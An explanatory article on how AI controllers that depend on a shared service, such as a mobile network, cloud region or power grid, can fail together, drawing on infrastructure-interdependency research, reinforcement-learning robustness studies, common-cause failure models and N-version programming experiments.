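# Correlated failure of AI controllers that depend on a shared supporting system

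## Background: controllers, shared support and the ways failures coincide

Correlated failure of AI controllers is the failure of many automated systems at about the same time because they all need the same service. Suppose several hundred driverless taxis in a city rely on one mobile network to reach the remote staff who help them when their software cannot settle a situation alone, and the network goes down on a busy evening. Each car keeps driving until it needs that help, for example when a police officer is waving traffic around a crash, and then it stops. Half an hour later, stopped cars are blocking dozens of junctions and delaying the vans sent to repair the network. None of the cars has broken down, and inspecting any one of them would have revealed no fault.

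A controller is a system that repeatedly reads the state of something and acts on it without waiting for a person. Thermostats are controllers, and so are the relays that cut off overloaded power lines. An AI controller's behaviour comes largely from training on data, whereas an older device follows rules that an engineer wrote. A shared support is a service that many controllers need and none of them supplies, such as electric power, a mobile network, one region of a cloud provider's data centres, timing signals from satellites, or a model that one company hosts for thousands of customers. The fallback is whatever a controller does when it cannot operate normally. The controller may stop, ask a person, or switch to another supplier. How well the fallback works depends largely on whether it needs the service that has failed.

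The evidence differs between fixed and learned controllers. Engineers have studied joint failure in fixed devices for decades, and they can tell from a device's settings what it will do when the voltage drops. Developers have to test a learned controller to find this out.

### Where AI controllers run today

Robotaxis are the AI controllers that the public sees most. On 4 July 2026 dozens of cars belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco, and some ran out of power and had to be towed (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). The city's mayor then asked for statewide standards on autonomous vehicles during major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). In November Waymo paused its San Francisco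 service during a storm after several cars failed to get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Many cars meeting a flooded or jammed road at once is a little different from all of them losing a shared service, but the effect on traffic is much the same.

Learned software also adjusts the cooling in some data centres, places orders on financial exchanges and tunes mobile networks. Software agents, programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks by operating other software, increasingly act inside companies' computer systems. It is harder to learn from public sources how these systems behave when they lose a supporting system than how robotaxis do, partly because anyone can film a car stalled in the street.

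Some AI in infrastructure advises people rather than controlling equipment. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the Australian science agency CSIRO, describes growing use of large general-purpose models in energy, water, communications, transport, health care and finance. Its worked example is an assistant that helps the operator of a transmission grid diagnose faults and plan maintenance. There is a real danger that an operator under time pressure may accept a bad recommendation, but the operator still decides whether to act on it. The assistant would become part of a controller, in the sense used above, only if its output went directly to the equipment.

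### Four kinds of dependence

The standard vocabulary for links of this sort predates current AI by two decades. *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001) set out a framework with six dimensions, which *Critical Infrastructure Dependencies* (Phillips) lists as the type of dependency, the type of failure, the coupling and response behaviour, the operating environment, the characteristics of the infrastructure and its state of operation. *Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Analysis* (Lewis and Petit) calls this the most widely used taxonomy in homeland security. It also distinguishes dependencies from interdependencies, which people often confuse. A dependency runs one way (A needs B), while an interdependency runs both ways and has to be analysed as two dependencies.

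Physical interdependency arises when each system needs a material product of the other. The passages that Penn State World Campus reprints from the 2001 paper give the example of a railway and a coal-fired power station, each of which supplies something the other needs. An AI counterpart would be a learned cooling controller that runs on grid electricity, in a data centre that hosts the forecasting software the grid's operator uses to balance supply. A power cut would stop the forecasts, which would make the grid harder to balance.

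In a cyber interdependency, systems depend on information that passes between them. The taxis in the opening picture depend on the mobile network in this way. A software agent depends on a hosted model in the same way if it sends the model every step of its work and cannot continue without the answer.

The geographic kind arises when systems are close enough for one local event to affect them all, even though nothing passes between them. The November storm affected several robotaxis in the same city in this way. Rinaldi and his co-authors describe a power line and a fibre-optic cable slung under the same bridge. Traffic on the bridge does not affect the messages in the cable, and the cable does not affect the flow of electricity, but damage to the bridge could disrupt all three.

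The 2001 definition classes a dependency as "logical" if its mechanism is not physical, cyber or geographic. One of its examples is cheap petrol causing congestion by encouraging holidaymakers to drive. Petit and Lewis, in *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses*, trace such links to human decisions. Waymo's November pause is a fair AI example, because the company's decision, rather than a flood or lost signal, would have taken cars on dry streets out of service. Yu, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Logical interdependencies in infrastructure*, criticise the category as a catch-all that means different things to different people and lumps market behaviour together with deliberately written rules. They add that the kinds of dependency often coincide. For example, gas and water pipes under one road are linked geographically, and also logically by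 the rules on spacing and repair that govern both.

The complaint has some force for AI, because one of the most important links between AI controllers doesn't clearly fit any of the four. Two water companies in different countries could each download the same model and run it on their own machines. They exchange no materials or information, and neither company's decisions affect the other. If the model handles a missing sensor reading badly, it will do so in both places. Thapa and colleagues make a related point, that AI adds "software-layer coupling" which traditional risk models do not fully capture. The closest fit is probably the bridge, with similar design in place of physical proximity.

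### Three ways for failures to combine

Peerenboom was also a co-author of a paper on water systems that defines the types of failure. Gillette, Fisher and colleagues, in *Analyzing Water/Wastewater Infrastructure Interdependencies*, distinguish three:

- A common-cause failure disrupts two or more systems at the same time through one event, such as a natural disaster. For AI controllers, the event might be an outage at a cloud region that stops every delivery robot whose route planner runs there.
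- A cascading failure is one in which the disruption of one system causes the disruption of a second. The halted robots block a loading bay, and a factory runs out of parts.
- An escalating failure makes a separate failure worse or slower to repair. A water main bursts for reasons of its own, and the repair takes longer because a road closure keeps the crew away. Stalled robotaxis could close the road just as well as a landslide.

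(Power engineers use "cascading failure" more narrowly, for a run of component failures inside one grid, each of which weakens it further.)

Whether a failure counts as a cascade or a common-cause failure depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. When a cloud region fails and a thousand robots stop, the failure has cascaded from the cloud to the robots. Among the robots alone, it is a common-cause failure, because no robot stopped another. This causes some confusion in writing on AI risk. Thapa and colleagues classify the flaw in a widely shared model as "propagation", but by the older definitions it is a common cause, because it reaches every user from one source without passing from user to user. An operator can guard against a common cause by varying suppliers, but stopping a cascade requires something that breaks the link between one failure and the next.

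How fast a failure spreads depends on coupling, meaning how much slack a link has. Gillette and colleagues contrast a treatment works that keeps a large stock of chlorine, and so can ride out a short disruption of deliveries, with electric pumps, which a power cut affects at once. The works has a loose link to the transport system, and the pumps have a tight link to the grid. A battery-powered warehouse robot has a loose link to the grid but may have a very tight one to the server that assigns its tasks. The pumps are an exception to a distinction that Thapa and colleagues suggest, in which physical failures spread over hours and leave operators time to respond, while failures that pass through AI can spread at the speed of automation.

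Slack is also limited. Gillette and colleagues describe a tool that simulates repairs many times to estimate how long an outage will last, then compares the estimate with the critical outage time, the point at which the consequences become very significant. An outage that ends before that point may do no harm, while one that lasts twice as long may do a disproportionate amount. In a population of controllers, reserves delay failures but don't necessarily spread them out. If a hundred phone masts have the same four-hour battery and a similar load, a five-hour power cut shuts them all down at nearly the same time.

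### Galaxy 4

Rinaldi and his co-authors used the failure of the communications satellite Galaxy 4 as their leading example. On 19 May 1998 it lost its orientation towards Earth and began to spin after the processors that kept it pointed had failed, as Carlowicz recounts in *Storms from the Sun* (2002). As many as 90% of the more than 44 million pager customers in the United States lost service, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite Problem Cuts Service to 90% of Pagers*. CBS News reported that the failure also knocked out card payment at many petrol pumps and took some public radio stations off the air. *Sky Falls on Pager Service*, in the trade paper RCR Wireless, reported that subscribers waited at least six hours, and in some cases three days, for service to return.

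Paging companies had considered backup systems but thought the cost prohibitive for such an unlikely event. Older networks that transmitted from the ground kept working. The satellite did carry a backup unit, but it also failed, and the reason is disputed. The satellite's owner, PanAmSat, blamed two unrelated faults, crystal growth in the circuits and a random event that it could not explain. Space scientists blamed weeks of solar storms that had filled the satellite's surroundings with high-energy electrons. On their account, the main unit and its backup were exposed to the same storms, so the second processor gave less protection than it would have if the two failed independently.

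The Galaxy 4 outage shows what a good fallback looks like, although it is poor evidence about controllers because pagers carry messages and don't control anything. A cardiologist in Los Angeles told the Los Angeles Times that he would spend the night at his hospital because its protocol required staff to call the doctor before making a decision. This fallback did not need the satellite and did not interfere with efforts to restore service.

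### The argument in four claims

The concern about AI controllers goes further than Galaxy 4 does. It consists of four claims, each of which needs the one before it:

(a) Many controllers share a support.

(b) Their developers trained or tuned them while that support was working.

(c) Losing the support takes all of them outside those conditions together.

(d) Their joint response damages the support, or damages the fallback.

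Sharing is in principle the easiest of these to establish, because contracts and network diagrams record it. But two companies that buy models from rival vendors may not know that both vendors rent the same cloud region. Lewis and Petit call such a link, one step behind the user's direct supplier, a second-order dependency.

It is usually safe to assume that developers tuned their controllers with the support working, since supports work nearly all the time and the data reflect this. But a developer can also simulate outages or train on records of past ones.

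The third claim concerns distribution shift, which in machine learning means a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained and those in which it runs. The word "together" matters in this claim because controllers would drop out one by one, giving operators time to react, only if they had different reserves and different trip thresholds (the level of disturbance at which each one stops).

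A correlated failure would be worse than a large inconvenience only if it damaged the support or the fallback. An ordinary taxi fleet depends on the mobile network, but not the other way round. If stopped cars block the repair vans, the two become interdependent, and the outage can prolong itself. The opening example includes this interdependence because it was easy to write in. Whether real fleets, grids and agents have it is an empirical question.

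Direct evidence on that question is thin. Of the 226 sources in their survey, Thapa and colleagues coded 157 as bearing on new capabilities for attack and defence, and 23 as bearing on the spread of failures between systems. They call the evidence on spread "comparatively sparse" and attribute this to the difficulty of observing such failures and confirming their causes. The tally probably understates what is known, because they counted safety failures only where these touched on security, searched for work on large general-purpose models and closed the search in January 2026. They would probably have excluded a network outage that stranded a robotaxi fleet with no attacker involved.

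In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept that failures may become correlated across institutions that share models or infrastructure. They also insist that evidence for one step in a pathway does not automatically support the other steps. By that standard, a log in which two hundred controllers stop within the same minute is good evidence that they have something in common. To show a cascade, an investigator would also have to find a later failure that would not have happened if those controllers had kept running.

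## Why controllers tuned to the same conditions fail at the same point

How a controller responds to losing a shared support depends on what its developers prepared it for, which for a learned controller mostly means what its training contained. The loss alone doesn't make it stop. Most of the evidence for this comes from learned controllers in simulation, and extending the findings from one controller to a fleet relies on a simple theoretical model.

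### What training leaves open when a support never fails

A learned controller has a policy, which turns its inputs into an action. Developers often train the policy by reinforcement learning, in which the policy acts many times in a simulator and an algorithm adjusts it towards the actions that earned more reward.

A policy that sets the cooling in a data centre might have as one input a flag that is 1 when an outside weather service is available and 0 when it is not. In a simplified version, the policy multiplies this flag by a weight w and adds a fixed offset b. The service always works during training, so the flag is always 1 and only the sum w + b affects the score. If the right sum is 3, a policy with w = 2 and b = 1 scores exactly as well as one with w = −4 and b = 7, and more training with the service up will not change that. When the service goes down, the flag drops to 0, so the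 first policy outputs 1 and the second outputs 7.

Which of the two the developer gets depends on chance. Plain gradient descent, the basic method of adjusting weights, changes w and b by equal amounts here because the flag is always 1, so the difference between them stays at its random starting value. A real policy is a neural network with far more weights, but the difficulty is the same. The support is constant during training, so training doesn't determine how the policy responds when the support is absent.

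Many controllers have no flag to mark a missing input. Instead, the surrounding software fills in a value, perhaps zero or the last one it received. If the input is the outdoor temperature in degrees Celsius, a zero on a July afternoon wrongly indicates freezing weather, and the policy cuts the cooling. An old reading is harder to catch, since 18 degrees was correct at dawn and is still plausible at three in the afternoon.

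Lamenza, Olivieri de Souza and Endler (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes*, make the same point about teams of simulated drones: filling an absent teammate's slot with a fixed value does not mark that value as invalid. Their results also suggest that a placeholder does little harm once the policy has encountered it often in training. Their comparison network received −1 in every empty slot, but because it was trained on teams of one to eight drones, it still learned to finish nearly every mission.

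### Changed observations and changed dynamics

An outage may alter what the controller receives, or what its actions achieve. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two by writing one step of a controller's interaction with its surroundings as a product of probabilities:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

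Here s is the true state, o the observation, a the action, s′ the next state and r the reward. Losing the weather service changes p(o | s). The data centre is as hot as before, but the controller's information about the weather is wrong. A failed cooling pump changes the dynamics, p(s′ | s, a). Every reading is still correct, but the same command removes less heat. The dynamics also change for a robotaxi that loses its mobile network, since it sees the street as well as before but can no longer get help by requesting it. They change too when a robotaxi reaches a junction where the traffic signals have gone dark and other drivers no longer behave as usual.

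Wibowo and colleagues tested whether the distinction matters in practice. They trained agents with three standard learning algorithms (DQN, A2C and PPO) to reach a goal on a 30-by-30 grid with ten obstacles. Each agent could see only the cells around it. After 250 of 400 episodes, they changed one component and let learning continue. In one version they shifted the agent's view by one cell in each direction, and in another they made the obstacles move one cell at every step. The table gives average success rates over five runs.

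| Algorithm | Last 50 episodes before the change | 150 episodes after, displaced view | 150 episodes after, moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 95.8% | 44.0% | 80.4% |
| A2C | 81.3% | 55.6% | 58.5% |
| PPO | 73.3% | 75.6% | 45.8% |

DQN lost more than half its success when the view moved and much less when the obstacles moved. PPO lost more when the obstacles moved than when the view did. Passing one kind of test is therefore weak evidence that a controller will pass the other. PPO was still improving when the change came, so its figures hide part of any loss. The experiment probably also understates the harm to a deployed controller with fixed weights, which cannot recover by learning.

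Wibowo and colleagues reprint results for a policy with fixed weights from an existing benchmark, Robust-Gymnasium. The policy was trained with PPO, without noise, to make a simulated robot run. Adding random noise to its observations after training cut its score by 84%, while adding noise of the same standard deviation to its actions cut it by 34%. Wibowo and colleagues warn that noise of equal standard deviation need not be equally severe in both places. Noise is also milder than an outage, because a noisy reading still carries information.

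*Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues, 2024) describes a good way to measure such losses, which it compares to a car crash test. An experimenter runs two groups of trained agents with the same random seeds and introduces a shift halfway through for only one group. In a deterministic simulation the two groups behave identically until the shift, so the untouched group shows what would have happened without it. The paper applies the method to Atari games with tampered images and to teams in which one agent replaces another. The method would work just as well for a failed data feed.

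### Tests on simulated power grids

Tests of learned grid controllers more closely resemble the outages discussed here. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) tests an already trained controller for a 14-substation test grid by corrupting its readings without touching the grid itself. At each five-minute step, a program had a 20% chance of corrupting one reading, either by setting it to zero (one time in five) or by multiplying it by a random factor. Faults lasted half an hour on average. The controller kept the grid running for about 95% as long as it did with clean data.

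This result is encouraging for scattered faults, but it is weak evidence about a lost data link. Faults start with a 0.2 chance per step and last six steps on average, so only about 1.2 readings are bad at a time, and most of those are wrong rather than blank. A failed link would blank all the readings at once. Which readings are corrupted also matters, and when Tjhay and colleagues trained a second program to pick the most damaging corruptions, survival fell below 30% of normal.

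Controllers appear to do worse on a changed grid, though the evidence for this is weaker. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, trained a PPO controller on a 14-substation grid and then forced a line out of service. The controller survived 50 of 200 steps on average, compared with 164 when the lines were intact. Adding a shield, which simulates each proposed action one step ahead and blocks any that would overload a line, raised survival to 158 steps. A two-level controller with a shield lasted all 200. The exact numbers deserve little weight because the paper still contains drafting notes about missing figures and two different accounts of when the line fails. The shield also needs correct readings and an accurate model of the grid, so a data outage could disable it along with the controller.

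Other results are more encouraging. Hoppe, Bouchkati and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids*, tested a learned controller on a model of a real local grid, where it reduced violations of the grid's limits by 98.9%. Measurement noise barely changed this result. Wrong assumptions about the grid's parameters had a larger effect, but the controller still dealt with most violations.

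Controllers that follow fixed rules are also sensitive to bad information. In *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty* (2026), a fixed rule of thumb kept a simulated grid running substantially longer when it received corrected estimates of demand. Some developers do train controllers to handle damage. *AI-Driven Stabilization in Power Grids through Controlling Line Admittances* (2026) presents a learned controller built to respond to line faults and tests it on the loss of single lines in a simplified model of the British grid.

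A controller trained with its support always running doesn't necessarily fail as soon as the support falters. The best counter-example comes from robots that share their plans by radio. In *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026), the training included no communication failures, yet the robots reliably reached their goals without collisions when communication was off for 75% of an episode. Performance broke down only at 95%. The robots refine their plans whenever messages get through, so a link that works a quarter of the time is apparently enough. In a complete outage, they would have no messages to use.

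### The threshold model

A simple model connects the single controller to the fleet. Each controller stops when stress passes its own threshold, so the share that stops depends on how widely the thresholds are spread. For devices that trip when the voltage falls too low, with thresholds that follow a bell curve of mean μ and standard deviation σ, the share tripped at voltage V is

share tripped = Φ((μ − V) / σ)

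where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. Suppose the thresholds average 0.75 of normal voltage. The figures are illustrative.

| Voltage, as a share of normal | Tripped if σ = 0.10 | Tripped if σ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 16% | almost none |
| 0.77 | 42% | 2% |
| 0.73 | 58% | 98% |
| 0.65 | 84% | almost all |

If the voltage falls to 0.73 instead of 0.77, the varied fleet loses another 16% of its devices and the uniform fleet loses nearly all of them. An operator who had seen the uniform fleet lose almost no devices at 0.77 would have had little warning of this.

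The table also shows an advantage of uniform settings. In the mild dip to 0.85, the varied fleet loses 16% of its devices and the uniform fleet loses none. Mild dips are presumably much more common than severe ones, so a company that gives every device the same tested setting will usually get better service. But in a rare deep dip, the uniform devices fail together, as real devices with matching settings have done when they disconnected from the grid.

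Identical thresholds are not enough to make failures coincide, because conditions may differ from device to device. If local voltages vary around the average independently of the thresholds, the two sources of variation combine:

total spread = √(σ² for thresholds + σ² for local voltages)

A fleet with identical thresholds but local voltages that vary by 0.10 would give the same 42% and 58% as the varied fleet in the table. Similarly, robotaxis with identical software ordinarily get stuck at different times because they are on different streets. A shared supporting system can remove this protection. When a cloud region stops responding, every controller that depends on it faces the same loss of service.

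In a complete outage, the spread of thresholds hardly matters because zero voltage is below every controller's threshold. Only differences in reserves, such as batteries, or in fallbacks can keep the controllers from failing together. The model is most useful for partial losses, such as a voltage dip, a slow network or a late data feed.

### Do separately trained models break at different points?

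A learned controller may have no trip setting, in which case its threshold is the point where its behaviour breaks down. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) measured this threshold for a simulated taxi that must complete a series of jobs without running out of fuel. They trained 100 neural networks to copy the same expert, varying only the random seed. They then used model checking, which computes every possible outcome instead of sampling some, to prove that 82 of the networks behaved identically and always completed five jobs, the task in the training data.

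Five of these networks were then given more jobs. At seven jobs, their probabilities of success were 0%, 100%, 0%, 18% and 94%. No test on the original task could have predicted which would do well, because the networks did not differ on that task. Still, their breaking points were close together, since all five succeeded at five jobs and failed at nine.

The general name for this is underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on test data resembling the training data. The policies with different values of w and b are a small example. D'Amour and colleagues contrast their finding with the common view that a mismatch between training and use should produce the same defects in every identically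 trained model. If that view is wrong, there is a serious objection to the claim that controllers tuned to the same conditions will fail together.

The evidence comes from image classifiers, medical models and language models rather than controllers. One experiment compared 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed used to train them. On ordinary test images, they averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. When the conditions changed to heavily pixelated images, the models diverged, and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points.

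All 50 classifiers also got much worse on the pixelated images. Their average accuracy fell 56 points to 19.7%, a drop far larger than the 2.4-point spread among them. For a user who needed the classifier to be right at least half the time, all 50 would have failed. Diversity among models protects a population only if it is large compared with the shock, and varying the random seed alone produced far too little here.

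Varying a setting may not be enough to make controllers fail at different points. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports results for versions of a PPO grid controller with different thresholds for undoing earlier changes to the grid. Against an opponent program, the versions listed survived an average of 4.6% to 5.0% of the steps, and none completed an episode. Individual runs may have ended at more varied times than these averages show.

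D'Amour and colleagues' point is easier to answer for a single company's fleet, because a developer who has tested one model will normally install copies of it rather than train a new one for each vehicle or building. All of Lamenza and colleagues' simulated drones, for instance, run one shared network. The copies have identical weights, including those that training left undetermined, as did the two water companies' downloaded copies in the earlier example. Differences in hardware or numerical rounding may vary the actions a little, but in the gridworld experiment the average success rate was higher under coarser rounding of the network's outputs than under any other change, for all three algorithms.

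The underspecification argument therefore applies mainly to controllers from different developers. If their models leave different things undetermined, buying from two vendors may make the controllers fail at different points. How much this helps has to be measured, and language models from different companies share many of their errors.

### Training on simulated outages

When controllers fail because their support never failed in training, the natural remedy is to make it fail during training. Lamenza and colleagues tried this with drones that fly between ground sensors to collect data. At each step, every drone had a small chance of failing permanently. They trained one policy with no failures, one with occasional failures and one with frequent failures, then tested each under all three conditions. Success rates stayed between 98.9% and 99.7% in every test, and the policies trained with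 failures did no better than the one trained without.

Training with different team sizes protected the drones. A policy trained only in teams of five did sharply worse as failures became more likely, while a policy trained with varied teams kept succeeding. When a team of five loses one drone, it becomes a team of four, a size the second policy had already trained with. Developers may not need to simulate each possible accident if ordinary training already covers the conditions that the accident leaves behind.

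This helps less with a shared outage, because the simulated drones fail independently. Even at the higher failure rate of 0.002 per step, the chance that all eight would fail in the same step is about 3 in 10²², and the simulator always keeps one drone alive anyway. The survivors also communicate reliably and learn of each loss immediately. In a real network outage, all the drones might keep flying without knowing where the others were.

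Work on software agents has a similar gap. These agents call outside tools, such as databases and booking systems, and *PALADIN* (2025) argues that existing training ignores the failures of those tools, "yielding brittle policies". It injected failures into recorded tasks to build more than 50,000 examples of recovery. In *Bench2Robust* (2026), such training raised performance under tool failures by 6 to 7 percentage points. But the failures tend to occur separately. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes one test environment that gives each tool a random failure probability, so all the tools would rarely fail at once. *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) says its own injected failures may not cover problems such as partial tool outages.

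An agent must also notice the failure before it can respond. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reports 1,920 trials with six language models. When a tool returned an error message, the agents treated it as a problem in 91.3% of trials. When the tool returned a wrong value in the correct format, as the frozen thermometer does, they did so in only 58.8%. They also reported problems that did not exist in 26.8% of trials. Noticing a fault does not ensure recovery, however. The only fault that clearly reduced recovery was a missing tool, which is also the tested fault most similar to losing a supporting system. Agents recovered in 39.9% of those trials, compared with a benchmark of 63.3%, the rate at which two fault-free runs agreed with each other.

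A total outage is also hard to train on. GRPO, a common method of reinforcement learning for language models, makes several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the missing support makes the task impossible, every attempt scores zero, none is above average, and the model learns nothing. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) identifies this problem and addresses it by turning errors into new training examples with simulated diagnostic feedback. Training could also reward better ways of failing. A robotaxi that pulls into a side street has done better than one that stops in a junction, but training can teach this only if the first scores higher.

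Even successful training on outages may leave the failures just as synchronised. Suppose training lowers the average trip threshold in the earlier example from 0.75 to 0.65 of normal voltage, and the standard deviation stays at 0.01 because every device receives the same new model. A dip to 0.73 now trips almost no devices, but a dip to 0.63 trips 98% of them. The fleet is safer because deeper dips are rarer, but it still fails all at once. To spread the failures out, the developer would have to deliberately give the devices different thresholds or fallbacks, and accept that some will drop out in disturbances that the rest could ride through.

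## How a common cause changes the odds of joint failure

If a backup generator fails to start on 1% of attempts, two generators that fail independently will both fail on one attempt in 10,000, and three will all fail on one in a million. But if all three draw bad fuel from the same tank, the second and third add no protection. Nuclear engineers had to deal with this problem early because reactor safety depends on redundant pumps and generators. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* dates the first guideline on modelling it to 1975. The most basic model engineers use is simple enough to apply to a fleet of AI controllers.

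### The beta-factor model

The model splits each unit's failure probability p into two parts. A fraction β (beta) comes from causes that hit every unit at once, and the rest comes from causes particular to that unit. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page in a software manual, spells out the main assumption, which is that all the units fail whenever the common cause occurs. The probability that all n units fail is then approximately

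P(all fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

For three generators with p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.001 and the second is 0.009³, or about 0.0000007. The generators fail together about once in a thousand attempts instead of once in a million, even though nine in ten of each generator's failures are independent of the others.

Adding generators barely changes the risk of joint failure. Two generators fail together 1.08 times in a thousand attempts, three fail together 1.00 times, and a fourth makes a negligible difference. Halving β would halve the risk, so a second fuel tank is probably a better purchase than a fourth generator.

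### A fleet of one thousand

Now suppose that each of 1,000 delivery robots has a 1% chance of failing on any given day, again with β = 0.1.

| | Independent failures | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 10 | 10 |
| Failures on an ordinary day | about 10 | about 9 |
| Standard deviation | 3 | 31 |
| Days on which all 1,000 fail | practically none | about 1 in 1,000 |

The averages match because 1,000 robots failing on the same day, once every 1,000 days on average, adds one failure a day to the long-run average. Such a day comes about once every 2.7 years, so there is a 69% chance that a whole year will pass without one. In the company's records for that year, the fleet would look slightly more reliable than it really is, and its failures would be scattered as if they were independent.

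Harm often doesn't grow in proportion to the number of failures, so the average number of failures isn't enough to estimate it. A crew that can repair 30 robots a day would keep up with independent failures, because more than 30 would fail in one day less than once in ten thousand years. If all 1,000 failed on the same day, the same crew would need more than a month to repair them.

Real common causes can be partial. A voltage dip, for example, may stop only the robots whose trip thresholds it crosses.

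### Estimating beta from few events

At the rate above, monthly tests of a plant's three generators would reveal one common-cause failure about every 83 years, on average. Engineers therefore pool records from many plants. They count failures within groups of components whose similarities make a shared cause of failure more likely. Guidance from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, lists mission, manufacturer, maintenance and environment as such similarities.

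Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, describe how the NRC and Idaho National Laboratory do this. They use a refinement of the beta-factor model that allows for partial failures. Its parameter α_k is the share of failure events in which exactly k of the m components fail:

α_k = n_k / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_m)

where n_k is the number of events that disabled k components. For one class of motor-driven pumps in pairs, α₂ is about 1.1%. Each such event counts as two pump failures, so this corresponds to a β of about 0.02, well below the 0.1 in the examples. With β = 0.02, three backups would still fail together 200 times as often as independence implies. The cause matters too: when the environment was to blame, α₂ for the same pumps was about 3.5%.

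Records of common-cause failures are sparse even after pooling. US plants recorded 164 common-cause events in 1997–2001 and 13 in 2017–2020. Every component failed completely in 25 of the earlier events and 2 of the later ones. Analysts therefore start from a general estimate, called a prior, and adjust it with any data they have on the component in question. The scarcer the data, the more the result depends on the prior. For strainers, which filter debris out of water, a prior built from strainer failures alone is two to three times higher than the general one, while for pumps and generators the component-specific prior is 40–70% lower.

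Estimating β for AI controllers would require similar records of how many controllers each event stopped. A pump design may stay in service for decades, but a company may replace the model behind its controllers several times a year, so records of the old model's failures would be only a rough guide to the new one's.

### Programs written separately

Identical copies of a program share every bug, so β is close to 1 for failures caused by bugs. N-version programming is meant to lower β. Separate teams each write a program to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether such programs fail independently.

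Twenty-seven students each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Nine were at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, and the experimenters told them not to discuss the work among themselves. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases to enter the experiment. All 27 then ran on the same million random inputs. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from a reference program's.

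Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, compared with about 127 times expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed.

Students at both universities had made the same mistakes. More than one allowed for only one of the two angles (zero and 180 degrees) at which three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others. This can make joint failures much more common. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, every program has a 50% chance of failing on a hard input, and none fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If their failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.0025% of inputs. Instead, they both fail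 on 0.25%, a hundred times as many, even though neither programmer influenced the other.

The result angered some supporters of the method, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students. They argued that the students who wrote the programs had followed a casual process with too little testing, and that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, pointed out that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates, and that the UCLA group had never tested for independence. Their best evidence was a NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, which used a development method close to the critics' own. Its analysis also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Knight and one of the critics, John Kelly, were co-authors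 of the study (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*).

Knight and Leveson were right that the programs did not fail independently, but their data also show that voting helped. The reply gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for single programs and 0.00004 for groups of three, which is about 17 times lower. If the programs had failed independently, the rate for groups of three would have been about 0.000001.

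Whether giving no output counts as a failure matters more for controllers than it did for the experiment. A critic argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only when most of its programs make the same mistake, because otherwise it can detect that there is no majority and give no output. Knight and Leveson replied that a system has failed if it gives no output when it should give one. Which view is more useful depends on whether the machine can stop safely. Their 1986 paper mentions railway signals around Gothenburg that turned red when two programs disagreed, and a train can wait at a red signal. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, while a robotaxi can stop safely on most streets, provided that hundreds of others don't stop at the same time.

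### Errors that AI models share

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common mistake was again geometrical. Many programs computed the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Taking a majority vote among groups of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program that accounted for more than half of all individual failures. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times.

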